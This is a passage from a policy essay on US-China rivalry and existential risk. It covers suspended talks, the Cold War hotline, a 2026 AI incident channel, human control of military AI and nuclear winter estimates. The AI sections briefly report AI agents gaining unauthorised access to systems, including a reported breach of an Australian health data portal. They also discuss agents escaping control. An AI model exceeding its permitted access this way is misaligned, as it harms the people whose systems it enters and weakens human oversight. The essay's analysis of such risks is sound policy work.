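Neither incident killed anyone, and the suspension doesn't explain all the risky behaviour in those months. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky intercepts of its aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade, but the increase began well before Pelosi's trip. The meetings had not guaranteed safety either. In 2001, three years after the two countries signed their maritime safety agreement, a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane and the Chinese pilot died. The suspension stopped the meetings for 20 months and left the Pentagon without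 an answer at a tense moment. It probably also raised the risk of an accident, though nobody has measured by how much.

The climate talks resumed sooner, after Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in November 2022. A working group that the two governments had promised in 2021 started work only after another agreement in late 2023. Any extra emissions caused by the delay are hard to trace, since both countries' emissions depend much more on their own energy policies than on the talks.

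Climate talks were convenient for China to suspend because the Americans visibly wanted them and China lost nothing immediate by stopping. Military talks were also convenient to suspend, because Chinese officials would rather American ships kept away from China than learned to operate near it safely. They have compared crisis arrangements to seat belts that encourage a speeding driver. If they think American fear of an accident is useful, they have little reason to reduce it.

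### The dispute over Covid-19

Chinese officials shared information about the new coronavirus too slowly in January 2020. Several Chinese laboratories had decoded its genome by 5 January, but no one published it until 11 January, when a Shanghai scientist's team did so without official permission. The American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. Publishing the genome a week earlier might therefore have brought the first tests and vaccines forward by about a week.

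Officials in Beijing did not cause all of the delay. A Chinese researcher had submitted a nearly complete genome to a public American database on 28 December. The database's staff asked for missing technical details, got no answer and did not publish the genome.

Chinese authorities also waited until 20 January to confirm that the virus was spreading between people. Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, estimated that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had begun its restrictions one week earlier, and 95% fewer if it had begun them three weeks earlier. These figures show how valuable an early warning can be, but they don't measure the harm caused by rivalry, because local officials were hiding the outbreak from Chinese citizens as well as from foreigners. Police in Wuhan reprimanded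 a doctor for warning his colleagues.

Rivalry had more to do with what happened next. The United States offered in early January to send experts, but China didn't admit an international team, which included two Americans, until mid-February. The United States had also weakened its access by cutting its disease agency's Beijing office from about 47 people to 14 over the previous few years. Better access might not have changed much, because the American government knew by late January that the virus was spreading and still lost most of February to faulty test kits.

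The longest-lasting harm may be that nobody has established where the COVID-19 virus came from. Investigators from the World Health Organization (WHO) went to Wuhan in early 2021, but China would not give them the raw data on 174 early cases. By then the American government was openly accusing China of a cover-up, and China had good reason to expect that the United States would use any damaging data against it. This failure to share information is the one most relevant to engineered pathogens, because if the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, laboratories everywhere needed to know which precaution had failed.

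### The hotline

In October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, the US government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a 3,000-word message from Khrushchev proposing a way to end the crisis. The Soviet ambassador sent his coded cables home through Western Union, which collected them by bicycle. Eight months later the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which opened on 30 August 1963.

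The hotline between Washington and Moscow was a pair of teleprinters rather than the popularly imagined red telephone, because leaders in a crisis need a written text and time to translate it. Its design let each side trust it at little risk. Each side wrote in its own language. The encryption machines were a commercial Norwegian model, and each country made random key tapes for its own messages and delivered them through its embassy, so neither government learned anything about the other's secret codes. Operators sent test messages every hour so that they could detect a failure before a crisis.

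The two governments exchanged about 20 messages on the line during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the aircraft he was sending towards the ship were only going to investigate. Leaders could still lie on the line. In December 1979, Brezhnev used it to claim that the Afghan government had invited Soviet troops in, two days after those troops had killed the Afghan leader.

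In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on when they had to use their hotline. Each promised to notify the other immediately if an unexplained incident might involve a nuclear detonation, or if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, whenever the event could create a risk of nuclear war. Each government could therefore tell in advance which events it would have to report.

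### Smallpox

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the WHO eradicate smallpox. The disease was still killing around two million people a year in 1967, when the WHO stepped up its campaign under an American, D. A. Henderson. The Soviet Union gave more than 1.4 billion doses of vaccine over two decades, and the United States provided money, experts and vaccine. The last natural infection was in Somalia in 1977.

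This cooperation continued through the Vietnam War and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. Sharing the vaccine revealed no secrets, because its basic method was older than the two countries' rivalry. Most of the fieldwork took place in third countries, and everyone could agree that success meant no more cases.

The Soviet Union helped eradicate smallpox while its scientists were developing the virus as a weapon. Alibek wrote that a Soviet medical team sent to India for the campaign brought back a virulent strain, which became the basis of the Soviet weapon. The campaign's success also made the weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating their people. Even so, eradication saved tens of millions of lives. The United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate on it despite their hostility because the benefit was huge and neither had to trust the other's general intentions.

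In both successes, each side recognised the danger, the task exposed little and the technical goal was clear. Climate talks met the first two conditions in 2022, but China suspended them anyway. Suspending cooperation works as punishment only when the side that suspends it can tolerate the consequences, and a government that cut the hotline during a nuclear crisis would immediately endanger itself.

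### The US-China dialogue on AI

The United States and China held an official meeting about AI in Geneva in May 2024 but never followed it with a second round. They tried again on 20 September 2026, when Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. According to Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026), Bessent said the two sides had discussed AI agents acting out of control and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

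The US and Chinese presidents endorsed the idea at their Washington summit that week. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November, and agreed on a communication channel for incidents. But *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, soon wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

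China and the US have held at least one session of the dialogue. China's commerce ministry counts a session at the September trade talks as the first, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A second round may have followed. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave its date as 27 November, but neither government seems to have published an account of it. As of 5 December, the two countries had not announced whether the incident channel was working, according to Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*.

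Officials have sometimes made plans sound like achievements. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the United States had established a new AI dialogue with China. But according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said only that the two sides "expect to exchange" good practices for testing advanced models before release. There is no public evidence that they have done so.

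The dialogue is also part of the trade negotiations, with Bessent and He in charge. This gives it senior attention and regular meetings, but makes it easy to suspend in a dispute over tariffs or chips, much as China suspended climate talks over Taiwan.

Military contacts have gone further. Chinese and US defence officials met in Washington on 2–3 November to discuss crisis communication. UA.News calls this the group's first meeting, while Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) calls it the fourth. UA.News may have meant the first since the September summit. The Pentagon announced no specific agreements. The two militaries also held maritime safety talks in Shanghai on 18–20 November, part of a series that had stopped in 2022.

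The governments have also promised a memorandum on military crisis communication. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), progress has been slow because American officials disagree among themselves. So mistrust of China is not the only obstacle, though the officials may disagree partly about how far to trust China.

### What counts as an AI incident

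Nobody has said publicly which events either country would have to report. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other. The White House also did not say which agencies would run the channel.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thought one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and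 unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

Under Triolo's definition, the United States might have had to make several reports in 2026 if agents had reached Chinese systems as they reached Hugging Face, whereas under Chan's it might have made none. A low threshold like Triolo's gives earlier warning, but it reveals more of the reporting country's weaknesses, and a government might start to ignore frequent reports. A high threshold is easier to accept, but the first report might come after an agent had spread too widely to stop.

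Triolo added that each government first needs rules that make its own companies report serious incidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. If a warning can take three months to reach an American ally, a hotline to Beijing would not help much until companies report faster.

Some Chinese experts seem open to such rules. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, proposed compulsory incident reporting like that in civil aviation, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. The same experts opposed slowing AI down. Countries can therefore agree to report accidents even if they disagree about whether to race, so reporting is one of the more promising topics for cooperation.

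A channel would help most when nobody knew the cause of a failure. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, warned on 5 December that if essential services failed in several countries at once, governments could mistake a technical fault for a deliberate act. The 1963 hotline addressed a similar danger. But a missile attack comes from a state, whereas an AI agent might belong to a company or a criminal, or be under nobody's control. The government sending the warning may not know who is responsible either.

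### Human control of military decisions

Trump and Xi discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using Trump's term for AI. In the same interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he gave a narrower version, that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not.

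VOA noted that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. In the Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". According to ABC News, Xi had said much the same about AI in general at the September summit, so the Chinese wording may be a familiar phrase rather than a new promise about weapons.

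The two governments made a clearer statement in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covered only that decision, and both governments included it in their written accounts. Neither country was known to want a machine to make the decision, so both gave up little by making the promise, and they set up no way to check that it was kept.

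The 2026 understanding would matter more if both sides kept it, because armies want to use AI for the decisions it might cover. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, told VOA that China's military hopes to use AI to gain an advantage by deciding faster than its enemies. He worried that commanders under pressure would come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defined which decisions must stay with people. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets takes part in the decision but has little control over it. In *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, Volný asks whether approving a whole operation would be enough, or whether a commander would have to confirm every strike. Neither government has said, and TechRadar notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that they have not explained how anyone would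 monitor compliance.

### Which safety knowledge rivals can share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, examines whether working together on safety research would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by planting a flaw in shared software. They conclude that two promising areas are verification methods and shared protocols, which are agreed procedures for matters such as when to test a model and who must approve its release.

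The same questions can sort the topics now under discussion between Washington and Beijing. The judgements in the table are rough.

| Topic | How it could help | What a rival might gain |
|---|---|---|
| When to test a model and who approves its release | Fewer careless releases | Very little |
| Notice that an agent has escaped, with signs to look for | Faster defence, less chance of mistaking it for an attack | Knowledge of a weakness until someone fixes it |
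| Ways to prove how someone has used a chip | Makes later limits possible | Some details of chip security |
| Detailed tests of skill in cyberattack or weapons design | Better detection of dangerous models | A guide to building those skills |
| Training methods that make a model follow instructions | Less risk of losing control | A more useful model, including for the military |

Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices covers both the first and fourth rows of the table. Officials could compare procedures almost immediately. But they might have to hand over questions and correct answers that would themselves be dangerous in order to share a good test of whether a model can help design a pathogen.

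The last row is the hardest to judge. If the United States found a reliable way to control very advanced AI, it would want to keep the advantage. But if it also thought Americans could die because China lost control of its AI, it would have a strong reason to share the method, just as it wanted the Soviet Union to have locks on its bombs. Its decision would depend on whether it feared a capable rival more than a careless one.

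Researchers in both countries publish openly and read each other's papers, so they already share much of the safety knowledge that governments could exchange in official talks. The talks are most useful for sharing what companies don't publish, especially information about accidents.

### How to tell whether the talks are symbolic

Sceptics can reasonably say that the two countries have agreed only to talk. The countries have not defined what counts as an incident, named officials to answer the line or put anything in writing about military AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, but he thinks talks could help each government understand the risks.

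The original hotline also came with no promise to change anyone's behaviour, so an agreement can be modest without being symbolic. The two governments' next steps would be better evidence. The easiest step would be to name the offices at each end of the line and test it regularly, as operators did from 1963. A published definition of an incident would go further, because each side could then accuse the other of failing to report one. Rules in both countries requiring companies to report incidents to their own governments within hours or days, rather than months, would also go further.

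The most convincing evidence that a rival is willing to share warnings would be a warning that embarrassed the sender. If China told the United States about an escaped Chinese AI agent before American companies noticed it, the embarrassment would make the warning what Kydd calls a costly signal. Silence after an accident that had clearly crossed the border would be strong evidence of unwillingness. Governments may keep such warnings secret, so outsiders might not know whether one was sent, but companies and independent researchers often detect unusual attacks themselves.

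The channel will also have to stay open when the two governments are in a dispute. Relations are fairly good at the moment, and The Korea Times reported that Trump was about to meet Xi for a fourth time in 2026. But China's conduct in 2022 suggests that another crisis over Taiwan could end the dialogue within days. If officials kept the incident line open through such a crisis, even if they suspended everything else, that would be much better evidence of its value than another joint statement.

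## How likely nuclear winter is to cause an existential catastrophe

If the great powers fight a nuclear war, most of the deaths might come from hunger, many of them in countries that no bomb hit. For that to happen, soot from burning cities would have to reach the stratosphere and cool the planet enough to ruin several harvests. Even then, the famine would be an existential catastrophe only if humanity died out or never recovered. Scientists argue most about the fires, and very few people have studied whether survivors would recover.

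### Which targets the weapons hit

The world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to figures from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI reported in IPS Noticias' *Potencias nucleares modernizan sus arsenales ante creciente tensión militar* (2026). Armed forces held about 9,745 for possible use, including 4,012 on missiles and aircraft. Many older studies of nuclear winter looked at wars with tens of thousands of large warheads, more than anyone now has.

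The US Congress ordered a new review in 2021, which left out radioactive fallout (Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). The National Academies published it as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Its committee thinks countries at war would be more likely to use about half their arsenals than all of them. The committee suggests that researchers model a large war with 2,000 warheads, a moderate one with 400 and a regional one with 150.

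The choice of targets may matter more than the number of warheads. In 2019, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez estimated how much smoke a war between the United States and Russia would produce. She expected each side to begin by firing more than 1,000 warheads at the other's nuclear forces. Many of those forces are in farmland or grassland, which has at most 0.55 grams of burnable material per square centimetre, compared with 12 in Russian cities and 18 in American ones. The amount of smoke therefore depends mainly on whether the war spreads to cities. Rodriguez's results are rough because her estimates of that risk span wide ranges: 7–81% for a Russian attack on American cities, and about half that for an American attack on Russian ones.

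She concluded that such a war would probably put about 31 teragrams (Tg), or 31 million tonnes, of smoke into the upper atmosphere, with a 90% range of 14 to 68 Tg. She gave an 11% chance of more than 50 Tg, her threshold for a severe nuclear winter. This estimate applies only if a war has already started and the main theory of nuclear winter is correct.

### Firestorms and soot

In a firestorm, many separate fires merge, and the rising column of hot air draws in wind from all sides. A strong enough column can lift soot into the stratosphere. Soot lower down soon falls or washes out in rain, but in the stratosphere it can stay for years. Sunlight warms the dark particles there, which makes them rise further. Of the only two cities that have burned after a nuclear attack, Hiroshima had a firestorm and Nagasaki did not.

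Two groups of American scientists disagree about how the climate would respond if India and Pakistan dropped a total of 100 roughly Hiroshima-sized bombs on each other's cities. One group, from Rutgers University, the University of Colorado and the National Center for Atmospheric Research, expects about 5 Tg of soot to reach the stratosphere and temperatures to fall worldwide. The other group, from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fireballs, the fires and the climate in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018). In this simulation, the fires produced up to 3.7 Tg of soot, but only about 0.2 Tg rose above 12 kilometres, and the cooling was slight, brief and mostly near the Arctic.

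*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces the dispute to how the groups treat the source of the soot and the type of fire. The Rutgers group objects that Los Alamos modelled a suburb rather than a dense city, used winds too strong for a firestorm, and stopped the fire simulation after 40 minutes. The group also objects that the simulation left out the heat released when water vapour condenses in the smoke, which would push the soot higher. Los Alamos later tried much denser fuel and still found that little soot reached the stratosphere, though critics doubt that result too.

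A third study suggests that both groups could be roughly right about the fires they modelled. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) simulated individual columns of smoke and fed the soot into a climate model. According to ZME Science, the simulated planet cooled by 1–1.5 °C when the bombs hit dense urban areas, but hardly at all when they hit suburbs.

Both sides also cite forest fires. Smoke from huge fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose into the stratosphere and stayed there for months, which the Rutgers group takes as evidence that sunlight lifts smoke. Reisner and colleagues point out that large forest fires have had little lasting effect on the climate. These observations don't conflict, because the fires put at most 0.02 Tg of soot into the stratosphere, 1/250 of the amount in dispute.

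The National Academies committee lists many unknowns about how cities would burn. Modern buildings contain different materials from those that burned in 1945. A blast wave can blow out flames, but it can also leave smouldering rubble that starts new fires. Rain inside the smoke column could remove an unknown share of the soot. The committee did no modelling of its own, so it could not settle the dispute. It asked American agencies to organise a systematic comparison of models. Brian Toon, one of the scientists who developed the theory of nuclear winter, complained that no federal agency had set up a research programme, according to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture he gave in October. A United Nations scientific panel is also updating the evidence on the effects of nuclear war, as Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) notes.

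### Cooling, harvests and famine

Scientists understand the next step better. If several teragrams (Tg) of soot reach the stratosphere, they will block sunlight and cool the land within weeks. In April 2026 a team from the University of Exeter published a model of a nuclear war on the border between Ukraine and Russia. *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia* (Piacente, 2026) reports that, in the model, the northern hemisphere cooled by about 1 °C in the first year, with drops of up to 5 °C in Russia and 4 °C in the United States, and the disruption lasted about six years. But the team assumed 5 Tg of soot and did not test whether such a war would produce that much.

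*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) compares the Los Alamos results with those of Xia and colleagues (2022), most of whom belong to the Rutgers group. Xia and colleagues combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would have no food by the end of the second year. The first five rows of the table describe wars between India and Pakistan. The last row describes a war between Russia and the United States with its allies, in which China is also attacked.

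| Soot in the stratosphere | Warheads | Size of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

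In the model, 5 Tg of soot cools the world's cropland by up to 1.5 °C and cuts harvests of the main crops by 7%, while 150 Tg cools it by up to 14.8 °C and cuts harvests by about 90% in the third and fourth years. The cold lasts for more than a decade but is worst in the first few years.

The last row is close to a worst case because it involves more warheads than all countries together now have on missiles and aircraft, and more than twice as many as the National Academies committee suggests for a large war. Rodriguez's central estimate of 31 Tg falls between the 27 Tg and 37 Tg rows, where 21–31% of people have no food. In 2019 she expected that much smoke to kill at least 36% of humanity, so the later crop models make a typical war between the United States and Russia look somewhat less deadly than she thought.

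The famine figures also depend on what people do. Xia and colleagues assume that:

- all international trade in food stops, so each country eats only what it produces;
- people eat all stored food in the first year;
- half the grain that now feeds animals goes to people instead;
- each country gives as many people as possible 1,911 calories a day and everyone else nothing;
- farmers don't switch to hardier crops, and nobody produces new kinds of food.

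The number of people who would starve depends heavily on what is assumed about trade. With 47 Tg of soot, 2.5 billion people could starve if trade stopped completely, but there would be enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world. Equal sharing is very unlikely after a nuclear war, but a complete end to trade is an extreme assumption too. With 150 Tg, no amount of sharing would feed everyone.

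Other omissions make the estimates too low. The model leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and the extra ultraviolet light that would reach crops through a damaged ozone layer. NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could bring down power, water and financial systems far from the explosions. That danger doesn't depend on soot, so it would remain even if Los Alamos is right.

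### Why billions of deaths need not mean extinction

Even in the 150 Tg scenario, about 1.4 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the model have enough food to survive. Some of them would die in the explosions or from causes that the model omits, but humanity would still be far from extinction.

Many of the survivors would live in the southern hemisphere, which has no nuclear-armed states and cools less because it has more ocean. In *The Precipice*, Ord singled out New Zealand and south-eastern Australia as places where he found it hard to see why people would not survive with most of their technology intact. Crop models partly support him, since in them the cold does little harm to Australian wheat, which grows better in some scenarios.

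*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 150 studies of how regions would cope with global catastrophes. It found that Australia, New Zealand, Iceland and parts of South America were well placed to cope with nuclear winter. But even Australia would need trade, and its alliance with the United States could make it a target. New Zealand has a small industrial base and would struggle to replace imported fuel, medicines and machine parts. The cold could also freeze water pipes across most land north of 25 degrees latitude, a danger that researchers noticed only recently.

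People could also eat foods that need little sunlight. Seaweed grows quickly in cool water, fungi grow on wood, and bacteria in factories can turn natural gas into protein. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* works out balanced diets from such foods for a 150 Tg winter. However, its results depend on how much industry, energy and trade survive, and nobody has yet tried to expand production of these foods at close to the necessary speed. A simpler option is to plant crops that tolerate frost. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* explores how New Zealand could feed its people that way without trade.

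In her later work on collapse, Rodriguez asked whether the survivors of various disasters would die out within about a generation. She thought this "very unlikely" after a nuclear winter that killed 90% of humanity and left 800 million people alive. She was less sure about a worse winter that, together with biological weapons, killed 99.99% and left 800,000, but she still thought extinction "fairly unlikely". She estimated that extinction becomes more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

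She gives several reasons. Survivors could live for a year or more on food and goods left behind by the dead, which would give them time to learn to farm and fish. Between one and two billion people already know how to grow their own food because they are subsistence farmers. A group of 100–1,000 people could be enough to repopulate the world, as long as it had a reasonable balance of men and women. For example, today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

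Her main argument is that many scattered groups would all have to fail. If there are n groups and each has a probability q of dying out, independently of the others, then:

probability of extinction = qⁿ

Suppose 8 million people survive and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If they live in 800 groups of 10,000, the chance that every group dies out is about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance rises to 45%, but a 99% chance of dying out is hard to believe for a group that large.

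The weakest part of Rodriguez's calculation is its assumption that each group would survive or die independently of the others. If there is a 5% chance of something that would kill every group, such as an engineered disease released during the war, then extinction is at least 5% likely, however many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges that her calculation understates the risk if the groups share dangers, but she thinks the damage would vary so much from place to place that their fates would be only weakly linked.

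Survivors of a nuclear war might not know how to feed themselves. Rodriguez describes European expeditions whose fit, well-equipped members starved in places where local people lived comfortably. More than 100 men on the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit did. City dwellers might do no better, although most would not be in the Arctic and some would have farmers to learn from.

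Toon compares nuclear winter to the aftermath of an asteroid impact 66 million years ago, which changed the environment in physically similar ways and wiped out about 75% of known species. But he also says that those changes were more extreme, and that no species then could store grain or build greenhouses. In their review, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins conclude that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

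### How a collapse could become permanent

Rodriguez's analysis of extinction leaves out permanent collapse and permanent oppression, so it should not reassure anyone about them.

One reason to doubt that survivors could rebuild industry is that it developed only once, with the help of coal that was easy to reach. People have since burned much of that coal, so a second industrial revolution might have to begin with worse fuel. But the survivors would have advantages over people in 1750, including libraries, scrap metal, modern crop varieties and the knowledge of which machines were possible. Some coal also remains close to the surface, and rivers can generate electricity without it.

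A slow recovery would probably not be very dangerous by itself. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate, based on how long humans and their close ancestors have survived, that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing extinction in any year. At that rate, even 10,000 years without industry would add only about one percentage point to the risk of extinction. The estimate may be too low for people weakened by a collapse, but it suggests they would have a long time to recover.

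Further war among the survivors is a more serious threat. The first war might leave thousands of warheads unused, and the surviving states would have urgent reasons to fight over food. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins warn that nuclear war would leave the world much less able to respond to other dangers. For example, a disease that a functioning health system could contain might kill the rest of a starving population.

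A harsh government could also take power during the famine and keep it. Jehn and colleagues found some historical evidence that societies with broad political participation cope better with sudden cooling, but hunger might lead governments to restrict participation instead. It is hard to say how long such a regime would last. Every past dictatorship has eventually ended, but most of them faced foreign rivals, and a regime in one of the few countries to survive might have none.

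These arguments show that permanent collapse is possible, but not how likely it is. The danger seems much greater if only scattered villages survive than if Australia or Argentina still has universities and factories. In most scenarios scientists have modelled, several whole countries survive.

### Published probabilities

The best-known estimates refer to different events, so they can look further apart than they are.

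| Source | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | 0.1% |
| 80,000 Hours | Nuclear war directly causes an existential catastrophe | Apparently the next 100 years | Less than 0.01% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | By 2100 | 0.074% |
| Nuclear experts, 2022 | Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | By 2100 | 0.55% |
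| Rodriguez, 2019 | Smoke exceeds 50 Tg | After a war between the United States and Russia | 11% |

The two forecasts from 2022 are medians from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists debated with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining, so a permanent collapse with a million survivors would count towards Ord's estimate but not towards the tournament's forecasts. The 80,000 Hours figure leaves out indirect effects, such as a weakened world succumbing to a later disaster. The organisation thought those effects were about ten times as likely as the direct ones to cause an existential catastrophe, which brings its total close to Ord's.

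In the same tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median expert gave 8%. Together with their answers on extinction, these estimates suggest that superforecasters expected about 2% of such disasters to end in extinction, and experts about 7%. These shares are rough because the medians come from separate questions, but they still seem high compared with Rodriguez's view that extinction would be very unlikely even after 90% of people had died.

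Estimates of the chance of war vary even more. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods* (2019) cites two models that put the chance of full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year. If that rate continued, the chance of at least one such war in a century would be 63%. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the tournament, the median expert gave only a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

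A simple multiplication helps to explain the gap between Ord's estimate and the one for direct risk:

risk this century = P(war) × P(severe winter, given war) × P(extinction or permanent collapse, given severe winter)

Suppose the chance of a war between the United States and Russia this century is 20%, and that such a war would have an 11% chance of causing a severe winter, as Rodriguez estimates. The chance of both is then 2.2%. Ord's 0.1% would require about 4.5% of severe winters to end in extinction or permanent collapse, while 0.01% would require only about 0.45%. No historical data could show which figure is closer to the truth, and both are compatible with the view that humanity would almost certainly recover. The calculation leaves out milder winters, which are more likely but easier to survive.

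These estimates all predate the National Academies report and the end of New START in February 2026. The treaty's end could increase the chance of war and the number of warheads used in one. The National Academies report gives little reason to raise or lower the chance of a severe winter, because it reached no conclusion on how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Someone who thinks Los Alamos has an even chance of being right about large wars as well as small ones should cut the 11% roughly in half. If Los Alamos were proved right, most of the estimated risk from nuclear winter would disappear, but a large war could still destroy the systems that supply food, power and medicine.

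## Comparing the two risks in numbers

The best-known estimates of the danger from rivalry are for great power war, and none isolates the harm that mistrust does through unsafe technology. Comparing that harm with the risk from nuclear winter therefore requires a calculation in which one number has to be a guess.

### What the estimates of great power war cover

Ord's estimate that great power war accounts for a tenth of all existential risk over the next century is the broadest of the three discussed here, because it covers more than the fighting itself. He told 80,000 Hours that he puts the total risk at one in six, so a tenth of it is about 1.7 percentage points. He did not say how much of that tenth comes from each type of catastrophe.

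Clare's 2022 model gives a 1–2% chance of an existential disaster by 2100. He starts from a chance of about 35% that great powers will fight a serious, direct war by then. More than 99% of the risk comes from weapons that do not exist yet. Three things have to happen before such a weapon causes an existential catastrophe, and Clare gives a rough probability for each:

| Step | If there is no great power war | If there is one |
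|---|---|---|
| Someone invents a transformative weapon | Above 50% | Above 50% |
| Someone uses it, deliberately or by accident | 5–30% | 30–70% |
| Its use causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

To see how these combine, take 60% for the first step. For the other two, take 15% and 5% without a war, and 50% and 10% with one. Then:

risk with a war = 0.35 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05%

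risk without a war = 0.65 × 0.6 × 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.29%

The total is about 1.3%, which is inside Clare's range. Ord's imaginary button would remove part of this risk, but even a century certain to have no great power war would carry a risk of 0.6 × 0.15 × 0.05, or 0.45%. War therefore adds only about 0.9 percentage points.

Nuclear winter contributes very little to Clare's total. He thinks a large nuclear exchange has perhaps a 5% chance of causing a severe nuclear winter, about half of Rodriguez's estimate, because scientists dispute the theory behind it. Even if a war happens, he puts the risk from lock-in by the victor and the risk from a second disaster after the war at about 1 in 10,000 each. His total doesn't include the risk from tension that stops short of war.

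In his later profile for 80,000 Hours, Clare widened the range to 0.05–2% this century, after trying two methods that gave very different answers. One used the political scientist Bear Braumoeller's statistical model of wars since 1816, which implied that each war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of causing extinction. At that rate, fifty wars in a century would carry a 1.5% risk. Clare thought this was too high, since leaders would have strong reasons to stop fighting before killing everyone.

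His other method was to add up the risks from each source. He put the direct risk from nuclear weapons at 0.01% and guessed that half of it, 0.005%, came through a major conflict. Assuming that biological weapons, AI, other future weapons and conventional war each contributed about as much, he got a total of 0.025%. He settled on 0.025–1% for an extinction-level war, then doubled that range because a smaller war might also do permanent damage.

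This range covers only the direct effects of a war. Clare notes that a breakdown in coordination could also make it more likely that someone unintentionally deploys a catastrophically dangerous AI system, but he gives no number for this technology pathway.

### The break-even share

Let D be the risk that a great power war leads to an existential catastrophe through nuclear winter, and let R be the total existential risk from emerging technology, whatever its cause. Both cover the same period. Let f be the attributable share of R, the fraction that would disappear if mistrust between the great powers were low. The technology pathway then contributes f × R, and the two pathways are equally dangerous when

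f × R = D, or f = D / R

If the true value of f is higher than this, the technology pathway is the larger risk. The table gives the break-even value for several sets of published figures, using each source's estimate for all nuclear war as a stand-in for D.

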